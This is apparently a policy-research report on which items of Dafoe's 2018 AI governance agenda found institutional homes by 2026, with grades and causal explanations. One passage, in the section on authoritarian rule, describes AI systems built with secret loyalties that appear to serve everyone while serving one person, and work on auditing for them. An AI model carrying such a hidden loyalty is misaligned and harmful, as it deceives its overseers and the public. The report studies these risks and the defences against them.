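By late 2026, organisations were paying people to work on at least part of each of the nine areas in Dafoe's 2018 agenda, but only two areas, AI safety and assessing AI progress, had a full institutional home for their main questions. The items with no home are narrower than these areas. Nobody has built a programme around the slow erosion of values through competition, and no global body can inspect AI developers. People did work on the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal for sharing extreme profits, but they later moved on.

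### Forethought and the nine grades

The record looks better than it did in 2023 mainly because of Forethought, a research non-profit with offices in Oxford and Berkeley. It studies how society could get through a transition to superintelligent AI. According to Forethought's *Careers*, its style and focus resemble FHI's, and it has some of the same people. One of them is Rose Hadshar, to whom Dafoe gave special thanks in 2018. According to Forethought's *Rose Hadshar*, she was a project manager at FHI and is now a researcher at Forethought.

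Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* gives a basic budget of $4.1 million for 2026, which would cover about 13 staff and is close to what GovAI spent in 2023. But Forethought had money only until mid-December 2026, and wanted another $3.9 million to expand and keep going until June 2027. Coefficient Giving and Longview had both endorsed it to donors in their networks. *Forethought has room for more funding* says that its work is so unusual that it depends mostly on private donors who closely share its outlook, and that they could not easily fill the gap. Forethought was still recruiting in August 2026, so it has probably raised some of the money. Even so, its funding doesn't seem secure for more than a year, so I count it as a partial home for the questions it studies.

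The grades in the table are for each part's main question, since nearly every part has a corner that somebody covers well.

| Part | Grade | Evidence, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mapping technical possibilities | Partial | Forethought models how quickly AI could speed up research and industry |
| 2. Assessing AI progress | Full | AISI and RAND test capabilities, and CSET measures talent, chips and data |
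| 3. AI safety | Full | AISI studies safeguards and control, and has funded some 60 outside projects on alignment |
| 4. Domestic and mass politics | Partial | AISI has a programme on persuasion; work on coups and surveillance is smaller or less secure |
| 5. International political economy | Partial | The Oxford Martin initiative and Carnegie publish on it, with no known long-term funding for the topic |
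| 6. International security | Partial | CSET, CNAS and RAND study rivals and near-term threats; work on ending a race is mostly papers and dialogues |
| 7. Values and principles | Partial | Forethought studies the character of AI systems and the value of moral diversity |
| 8. Institutions and mechanisms | Partial | LawAI works on legal safeguards, and Forethought on what long-run institutions should aim for |
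| 9. Positive visions | Partial | The Future of Life Institute has run a contest, and Forethought has offered to mentor researchers |

The seven partial homes are very unequal. International security is a large, well-funded field that neglects one of Dafoe's central questions. The rating for positive visions would drop from "partial" to "none" if two small organisations stopped working on them.

### Ideal institutions and positive visions

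Dafoe's long-run goal was something like a constitution for a world with advanced AI. It would settle who may decide what, by which voting rules, and who receives which information. He thought safety might require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down, so he asked for the least restrictive arrangement that would work.

He wanted the field to recruit political scientists and economists, who already study how to design institutions, instead of "trying to reinvent good governance". He didn't call for a new institute to do this work. Its natural home was a university department, but the university centres that took up AI governance mostly had their political scientists work on security, regulation and public opinion.

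Forethought has come closest to addressing the question, though its approach is philosophical. Its plans for 2026 included asking whether liberal democracy is enough to reach a nearly ideal future, and whether people today should leave some decisions to later generations. It is also interested in "viatopia", roughly a state of society from which people could reach a very good future without agreeing on one now. This work is about what institutions should aim for, and doesn't cover the details of their design, such as voting rules.

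AI companies are arguably a partial home for the part on values, because they decide how their models should behave and publish documents about it. Forethought has advised some of these companies. But each company decides only for its own products and can change its decision at any time, whereas Dafoe wanted principles that groups with conflicting values could all accept.

The agenda included positive visions because a simple picture of the gains from safe AI might persuade rivals to cooperate. If those gains are enormous, rivals are foolish to risk them by fighting over shares. Dafoe's only suggestion for a name was "Paretotopia?", in a footnote, after the economists' term "Pareto improvement", a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

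The Future of Life Institute's page *Anna Yelizarova* lists a "Worldbuilding" contest among the projects she led there. *Forethought*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, advertises mentoring on concrete visions of a good society after AGI. A contest is an easy way to collect many visions. Dafoe needed a vision that both American and Chinese officials would find attractive. Finding one is much harder and would mean testing candidate visions on people like those officials.

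### Authoritarian rule and concentrated power

The first danger on Dafoe's list was a totalitarian government that nobody could overthrow. He asked researchers to map the technologies that might produce one, including lie detection, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and to propose safeguards. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officers, who sometimes refuse orders, and autonomous weapons could remove that check.

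In April 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, extended this argument to all the people whose cooperation a coup requires. They describe three dangers:

- AI systems that replace officials or soldiers could be loyal to whoever leads the institution.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it seems to serve everyone while really serving one person.
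- A few people could have exclusive access to abilities that are useful in a coup, such as planning or hacking.

They propose rules on legitimate uses of AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and giving several independent groups the means to resist. Forethought has since worked with AI companies on ways to audit models for secret loyalties, and with think tanks on draft legislation. In 2026 it had one staff member whose main job was to put its research into practice, and it planned to hand its work on military command structures to organisations better placed to do it. A defence think tank that accepted this work could give the question a much more secure home.

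Further evidence suggests that the item did find an institutional home. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie study by Steve Feldstein, Shreya Joshi and others, examines how AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency but also helps activists organise and expose corruption. Dafoe had raised both possibilities. AI Now Institute's *Research Archives* lists privacy and surveillance, inequality, and market competition among its standing research areas. AI Now developed outside the group around Dafoe's agenda and focuses more on the power that companies and governments already have.

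Extreme power concentration still has few researchers. The essay *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* names only Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI as the main groups working on it, plus some scattered individuals. Its author belongs to EuroSafeAI and wants more people to join, but the list would still be short with a few more names.

Forethought's newsletter also published *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers want. It combines gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, so the exact figure means little.

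The ranking of the routes is more useful. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government, while routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. If that is roughly right, moving control of AI from companies to the state could reduce the risk from company leaders but increase the larger risk involving heads of government.

### Values worn away by competition

The fourth danger on Dafoe's list was that everyone might gradually give up what they care about to stay competitive. Suppose a company keeps people in charge of important decisions because it thinks people ought to make them. A rival hands the same decisions to AI and becomes faster and cheaper. The first company must then copy the rival or shrink. Competition like this can lead to a world nobody wanted, even if nobody is malicious or mistaken.

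Dafoe did not give this danger its own numbered part. His questions about races touch on it, but he proposed no programme or body to deal with it, so an institution looking to the agenda for projects would have found little on this danger to adopt.

The nearest later idea is "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, lists it as an "emerging priority" rather than a "core problem" like extreme power concentration. *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing its article on concentrated power, treats the relative importance of gradual disempowerment and deliberate power grabs as an open question.

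Gradual disempowerment overlaps with Dafoe's problem but is not the same, because people could keep full control of their AI systems and still spend everything they have on outcompeting each other. Dafoe's version gets a grade of "none", and nobody seems to have tried and failed. Anyone who treats the two as the same question could reasonably raise the grade to "partial".

### A body to inspect or build advanced AI

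Dafoe's four models for an international body ranged from an agency that sets safety standards to one that controls the technology itself. He also listed six conditions that make cooperation more likely. He thought AI did badly on four, because it was unclear what an agreement should contain, compliance would be hard to verify, being cheated could be very harmful, and the temptation to cheat was strong. He was more hopeful about the other two, which were a shared interest in avoiding disaster and enough trust to negotiate. In 2018 he thought China and the West had a fairly cooperative relationship by the standards of past arms races.

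Governments have built parts of the weaker models. The international network of institutes works on common testing methods, which a standards agency would need, but it doesn't decide what counts as compliance. The EU AI Office can enforce rules, but only in Europe. The Oxford Martin initiative's blueprint for joint development is closest to the fourth model, but no government has adopted it.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess existing research on the technology's opportunities and risks. Its assessments could help governments agree on what a treaty should cover, but the panel has no power to enter a data centre or test a company's model. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI, which are a large part of what would make an AI race dangerous.

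Research on international bodies has a partial institutional home, but the inspectorate does not exist. Burnham's plan to raise independent verification at the G20 in 2027 may be the closest thing to an official attempt to create it.

### The Windfall Clause

Dafoe suggested in 2018 that people might agree more easily to share future wealth while nobody knew who would own it. GovAI developed this idea into a proposed contract in which an AI company would make a binding promise to donate part of its profits if they ever became historically extreme. *The Windfall Clause* appeared as a short version (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) and a full report (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020).

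The amount depends on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The proposed scale works like income tax, with a higher rate on each higher band. The last column applies this scale to an imaginary company with profits of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate on profits in the band | Owed on a $5 trillion profit |
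|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, as profits don't reach this band |
| Total | | $488.12 billion, about 10% of the profit |

O'Keefe and colleagues tied the bands to world output because a profit that looks extraordinary today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. The total owed rises smoothly, so a company never gains by keeping its profits just below a threshold. The rate in the 1% band is close to what large American companies already give to charity. This band would let signatories practise with small payments and make it harder for them to argue later that they never meant to be bound.

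When the bands were proposed, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output. The third band, where the windfall begins, was still empty in December 2025, when Hadshar (2025) noted in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earned as much as 1% of GDP.

Directors must act in their company's interest, so the lawyers had to show that such a promise would be legal. They argued that American courts judge a decision by its likely cost when the directors made it. In 2005, for example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later brought him over $5.3 billion before tax. The company had been worth about $100 million earlier that year, so that sum would have been absurd pay, but nobody expected the options to be worth so much.

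O'Keefe and colleagues argued that signing would cost a company little. They imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, after which it would pay $488 billion a year forever. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million. Their stated assumptions give about $1 billion, but even that is modest for the whole commitment, given that the most generous corporate donor of 2015 gave over $400 million in a single year.

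The promise becomes much more expensive as the windfall gets more likely and nearer. If the annual payments stayed the same, a company that saw a 10% chance of starting them in ten years would face an expected cost of roughly $200 billion. The best time to ask companies to sign was therefore when a windfall still seemed far-fetched.

No major AI company is known to have signed. OpenAI, which helped fund the 2020 report, had a related arrangement that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

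Meanwhile the authors dispersed, and the Future of Life Institute began working out who would receive the money. Yelizarova considered several legal forms, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and an Islamic charitable endowment, according to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity and give everyone a minimum income, starting with the poorest. In late 2024 the Future of Life Institute was turning the project into a separate non-profit.

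The new organisation has since moved towards advising governments. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast page from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it a "policy accelerator". Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* catalogues policies for job loss and for sharing AI's gains. The original interest remains, and Yelizarova still argues for a global system of dividends in *The Missing Institution*. But no one now appears to work mainly on getting companies to sign a contract. The Clause itself is best graded "lost home", while the wider question of sharing AI's gains has a partial home at the Trust.

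### Job loss and redistribution

Dafoe's agenda put job loss and inequality within a country under domestic politics. Under political economy, he asked whether countries would compete to cut taxes on AI companies until governments could no longer afford to support people who had lost their jobs.

Economists had studied automation long before 2018, and the agenda cites their work, so measuring job loss never depended on AI governance researchers. CSIS recommends a study of AI's recent effects on employment by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a standing research centre. GovAI has employed a researcher on automation, and AI Now lists labour among its research areas. The work that lacks an institutional home is mostly on what to do about large-scale job loss, and especially on how to share the gains across borders. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper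 from the Oxford Martin initiative whose 19 authors include Yelizarova, found that AI governance had no systematic mechanisms for this.

The largest new sum comes from the OpenAI Foundation. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba commit an initial $250 million to measuring AI's economic effects, supporting workers, and designing ways to share the gains. They want to study windfall taxes, a shift in taxation from labour to capital, and public wealth funds like those of Norway and Alaska. The foundation was building its own team as well as planning grants, so it could become a full institutional home for this work quite soon. That would be awkward because the foundation's wealth is largely OpenAI shares, and it would be funding research into taxes that could lower their value.

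Britain's contribution is much smaller. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry and how the country should prepare. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the Budget's funding for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million.

The promised money doesn't yet count as an institutional home. An annual sum is good evidence of funding for more than one year, which is often the hardest sign of uptake to find. But the sentence announcing the money names no team to do the work, and six weeks is too soon to expect findings. That could change quickly if the Treasury gives the money to a permanent group, since £10 million would employ about 100 researchers at a full cost of £100,000 each.

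Even then, the group would cover only part of the item. The Treasury wants to understand changes in work and help people into jobs. It did not ask how to tax an AI company whose profits arise in another country, or what people should live on if there are too few jobs. It also gave workers' worries as a reason for the research, and those are enough to explain it without any influence from the 2018 agenda.

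### The case for leaving some questions alone

Dafoe gave reasons to neglect parts of his own agenda. He thought the questions about domestic politics were generally less relevant if AGI arrived within ten years. He also thought political economy mattered most while AI offered no strategic military advantage, because security would dominate once it did. Someone who expects very advanced AI soon can therefore defend funding tests of dangerous capabilities before studies of how inequality changes governments over decades.

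This argument works for slow trends. It is much weaker for coups and sudden job loss, which could arrive along with the technology.

In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but advises most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly for now, because the field is young and badly executed plans could backfire. It makes an exception for people who are well placed to help. The risk of backfiring is a good reason to be careful about campaigns and new laws, but a weaker reason to avoid research, which is how people would find out which plans are bad.

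The Windfall Clause may have deserved to lose its institutional home simply because of its own weaknesses. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxation might be better overall, since elected governments would then decide how to spend the money. They argued that the Clause would be easier to start, because it needs the consent of individual companies instead of a political majority, and that it could send money across borders. They also admitted that a determined company might manage to break its promise.

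Neglecting a question does more harm if nobody can return to it later. Political scientists can design voting rules for an AI agency about as well in 2030 as they could have in 2020. The Windfall Clause, however, relied on companies promising to share extreme profits before they expected to earn them, and companies become less likely to sign as their expected profits rise.

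## Why were some items taken up and others not?

The Windfall Clause and tests for dangerous capabilities both began with small groups of researchers, but only the tests have a permanent home. Five explanations could account for differences like this. An institution may take up an item because:

- someone can turn it into a measurement;
- a security agency wants the answer;
- a private funder pays first;
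- a committed person joins the right organisation;
- it threatens neither the host government nor the companies whose cooperation the work needs.

Every organisation has to leave some questions out. Fraussen, Halpin and Nownes point out in *Why do interest groups prioritise some policy issues over others?* that interest groups cannot advocate on every issue they consider relevant. The issues they leave out are harder to study because there is less to look at. In *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks*, Carpenter (2007) held focus groups with humanitarian practitioners about one such issue, the stigma against children born of wartime rape. Neglected items matter as much as adopted ones in this report, because a researcher who looks only at successes can't tell whether the failures had the same advantages.

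### Questions with a score

If measurement is what matters, institutions should have taken up the items that researchers can turn into tests and passed over the rest. The first government institutes fit this pattern well. Araujo, Fort and Guest compared the British, American and Japanese institutes in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) and found that evaluations were central to all three. Test results are useful to governments because officials can decide in advance what to do if a model fails. The results also help with research, technical standards and agreements with other countries.

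The institutes also had a method ready. According to Araujo and colleagues, companies and a few non-profits started the field of safety evaluations in late 2022 and early 2023, just before Britain announced its taskforce. Dafoe had asked for measures of AI capabilities in 2018, but the fact that capabilities could be measured in principle made little difference until models were good enough to worry ministers and somebody had working tests.

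Job loss fits this explanation least well. Economists were measuring the effects of automation long before 2018, but the AI Security Institute included labour-market changes only in a programme it described as new for 2025, and the large sums came in 2026. If being measurable were enough, an AI institute would probably have taken up the subject sooner.

Alignment was taken up even though success is very hard to measure, since nobody knows how to guarantee that a system is aligned. AISI lists alignment among its main research questions and made it the subject of its largest grant programme.

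Measurability better explains which part of a question an institution adopts. AISI took up persuasion, which it can test on volunteers, and left out surveillance and dictatorship. Araujo and colleagues cite critics who argue that testing a model in isolation is not enough to understand its effects in the settings where people use it. An institute that picks questions because it can test them will tend to miss those effects.

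### Security clients

An institute that serves security agencies can be expected to keep the items those agencies can use and drop the others. CAISI's renaming is a fairly good test of this. The institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks, but its list of tasks no longer included autonomous AI or harm to the public.

Security officials can also influence an agenda before anyone starts the research. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), RAND and the security firm Irregular invited 30 experts to early interviews and held five, each lasting about an hour. The interviewees included people from the American and British governments. The interviews informed a first list of 60 possible projects, which gave officials a say in the list without a contract, though five interviews can't have determined all of it.

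The theft of model weights is plainly a security question, yet RAND had to rely on donors to study it. An agency may not yet realize that it badly needs an answer.

This is also a reason to doubt that security language is enough to make states act. Some campaigners and scholars assume that presenting a problem as a security threat makes action more likely, an assumption that *The Effects of Using Security Frames on Global Agenda Setting* (Duygulu Elcim, 2015) called under-analysed. Think tanks now describe loss of control in the language of military intelligence, but CAISI's official tasks still don't include autonomous AI.

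On this evidence, a security client matters more for continuing work on an item than for starting it. Weapons and cyber testing continued after changes of US president and UK prime minister.

### Private money first

If private money determines which questions are taken up, donors should fund a question before governments do, and questions without donors should not be taken up. The best example is work on the theft of model weights, which RAND could begin before its usual clients would pay for it because Open Philanthropy gave it money. Research on controlling AI systems spread in a similar way, from Redwood, which had private funding, to AISI.

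The most relevant published research on funders and think tanks is about nuclear weapons. Egeland and Pelopidas, in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, summarise their survey of the funding of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks. All 45 acknowledged money from companies that work on nuclear weapons, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. They also interviewed think tank analysts and grant managers, and identified three ways in which funders affect the work:

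1. In rare cases a funder, or a director acting for one, suppresses a finding. One analyst described how a major funder's intervention had ended an entire project.
2. Analysts censor themselves. Most of those interviewed admitted to avoiding topics or softening arguments so as not to offend a current or possible funder.
3. Funders choose which organisations and research agendas to support. Egeland and Pelopidas consider this the most important of the three.

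The journal version, *No such thing as a free donation?*, concludes that such funding has real effects on intellectual freedom. The interviews support this better than the survey does. Every think tank in the sample took the money, so there is no comparison group without it. Most don't disclose how much they received, so a think tank that gets 2% of its budget from a defence ministry counts the same as one that gets half.

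The third mechanism applies well to AI governance, where a few donors have chosen which organisations could grow. There is less evidence for the first two. RAND's 2024 study of biological attacks, for example, did not confirm its funder's fears. The funders' motives also differ. Egeland and Pelopidas worry about funders with a stake in the existing nuclear order, whereas Open Philanthropy was trying to get institutions to study dangers they had ignored.

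China fits this explanation least well. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT took up frontier risks with state backing, and there is no sign that a private donor had to pay first. Elsewhere, private donors paid for Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups, but no government institute has taken up the subject. Private money probably brought some work forward by a year or more in Britain and the United States, but institutions can take up an item without it.

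### The right person in the right place

If uptake depends on committed people, an item should enter an organisation with such a person and suffer when that person leaves. Matheny's arrival at RAND fits the first half of this prediction. The Windfall Clause fits the second, since nobody replaced its authors after they moved to other work.

Jade Leung's career fits this explanation much less well, because she joined AISI but its research agenda did not include the questions in her thesis. CAISI took up two of Dafoe's questions, although nobody from his early circle is known to have helped.

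Practitioners in another field also seem to give individuals less weight. For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), researchers held focus groups with people working on human security, a field concerned with threats to people more than to states. They asked how the powerful organisations at the centre of advocacy networks choose their issues. Participants mentioned five kinds of factor:

- the person promoting the issue;
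- the organisation that might adopt it;
- the wider political context;
- the issue itself;
- relations within the network.

When they assessed specific issues, they brought up the last two much more consistently than the others. This is only moderate evidence against the importance of individuals, because people may not notice how much a persuasive colleague affected them. Relations within the network could also include who knows and trusts whom, which is often how a committed person gets hired.

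A comparison between countries supports the explanation better. France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, and neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI would be difficult to control, according to Singer and colleagues. China's association launched the following month and called for early warnings about AI that could cause catastrophes. All three countries built networks out of existing organisations, so that structure can't explain the difference. China's association had founders, such as Andrew Yao, who had been warning about extreme risks for years. But the three governments' priorities also differed, and France was putting innovation ahead of safety.

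An institute's choice of topic can also affect who joins it. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the focus on frontier safety may have helped the American institute recruit Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, and the British one recruit Geoffrey Irving. If so, the topic attracted committed people, who then made it more secure. An individual seems to matter most when several organisations could take up an item but none has yet.

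### Questions that threaten nobody powerful

The fifth explanation predicts that a government institute will avoid questions that embarrass its own government, and that any institute relying on companies for access will avoid questions that would harm those companies too much. Of the agenda items, concentrated power fits this explanation best. Researchers are interested in it, it has some private funding, and it is obviously connected to national security, but neither AISI's risk domains nor CAISI's official tasks include the danger that a head of government might use AI to seize power.

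Araujo and colleagues write that the first institutes concentrated on technical work and had no regulatory powers, which spared them bureaucracy and political conflict. Similarly, China's network imposed no requirements on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports, conclude that ideas about AI safety can spread between countries when they complement national interests.

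The EU AI Office is the clearest exception. It has legal powers over companies, so their objections matter much less to it. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists regulation first among the Office's functions and research first among the American institute's. Even institutes that rely on companies' voluntary cooperation for testing pose a small threat to those companies. AISI publishes the weaknesses it finds in their safeguards, and Araujo and colleagues think companies cooperated partly because they feared stronger enforcement if they refused.

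This explanation is also too easy to apply after the fact, because nearly every neglected question threatens somebody. A government that has no intention of staging a coup might welcome research on how to stop a general from staging one. The explanation is most convincing where an institution took up only the part of a question that didn't threaten it. For example, Chinese companies promised to test their models, but their pledges included less than the Seoul commitments about which test results would require them to act.

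### The same cases side by side

The table applies the five explanations to six items. Some of the entries are judgements that a reasonable person could dispute.

| Item | Outcome by late 2026 | Measurable | Security client | Private money first | Committed insider | Threatens nobody powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Full home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment | Full home | Poorly | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
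| Dangerous capabilities, in China | Close to a full home | Yes | Unknown | None known | Yes | Mostly |
| Job loss | Partial home, after years | Yes | No | Little | Few | Mostly |
| Concentrated power | Partial home | Hardly | No | Yes | Only outside government | No |
| Windfall Clause | Lost home | No | No | Yes | Until they left | No |

Biological misuse is the least useful row for choosing among the five explanations, because all of them predict its success. It becomes useful when compared with concentrated power, which also had private money and committed researchers. Those two shared advantages can't explain why biological misuse has a full institutional home and concentrated power has only a partial one.

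Institutions were slow to take up job loss even though it had been measured, so a measurement isn't enough. A good one isn't necessary either, because they took up alignment without one. The Chinese case suggests that private donors aren't necessary. Two possible explanations remain: a security agency wanted the research, or the research didn't threaten the government. These are hard to separate because security agencies rarely ask for research that threatens their own government. Job loss threatened few governments and was still taken up slowly, so the absence of a threat isn't enough. Demand from a security agency may not be necessary, since none is known to have asked for alignment research.

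AI companies also had a reason to support alignment research, because they want models that do what their developers intend. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all supported AISI's grant programme. The explanation that best fits all six rows is therefore that an item gets secure institutional support when some powerful body wants the answer and no powerful body objects to the question. No powerful backer of the AI institutes wanted research on job loss until 2026, when the Treasury and the OpenAI Foundation promised money for it.

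The claim that items were taken up because a powerful body wanted an answer is nearly circular, because the easiest way to tell that a body wants an answer is that it pays for one. A fair test would need evidence of demand from before the programme began, such as a minister's request or a contract brief. That evidence exists for some of AISI's testing, but there is little of it for alignment.

### How much a few cases can prove

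Five yes-or-no explanations can combine in 32 ways, and six rows can cover at most six of them. The institutes also aren't independent cases. Araujo and colleagues write that the process leading to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced all three of the first institutes. If the American and Japanese governments were partly copying Britain, the three institutes' shared interest in evaluations is closer to one decision than to three.

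Anyone judging in 2026 whether a question was "measurable" in 2018 already knows what happened to it, and that knowledge can skew the judgment. Official descriptions can also mislead. The OECD describes AISI's change of name as broadening its mandate to include AI-enabled cyber threats, but AISI had been testing models for cyberattacks since at least April 2024. A researcher who dated the item from the new mandate would place it almost a year too late and might wrongly credit the change of government for it.

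Secrecy makes some explanations harder to check than others. AISI keeps part of its research agenda secret, and intelligence agencies publish much less. One of them could have a staffed programme on AI-enabled coups without outsiders knowing, which would remove the strongest support for the fifth explanation. Funding can be equally hard to trace. Over a third of the top American foreign policy think tanks disclose nothing about their donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America*, so outsiders can't tell whether a private funder paid first for their work.

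The explanations also overlap. At RAND, the contributions of Open Philanthropy, Matheny and the security agencies depended on one another.

The OpenAI Foundation's economic research could help distinguish between these explanations. The foundation will fund work on both job loss and the taxation of AI profits, and researchers can measure or model both, but only the tax work could directly reduce the value of the foundation's OpenAI shares. The fifth explanation will look weaker if both lines of work are still going in five years, and much stronger if the foundation keeps measuring job loss but drops the tax work.
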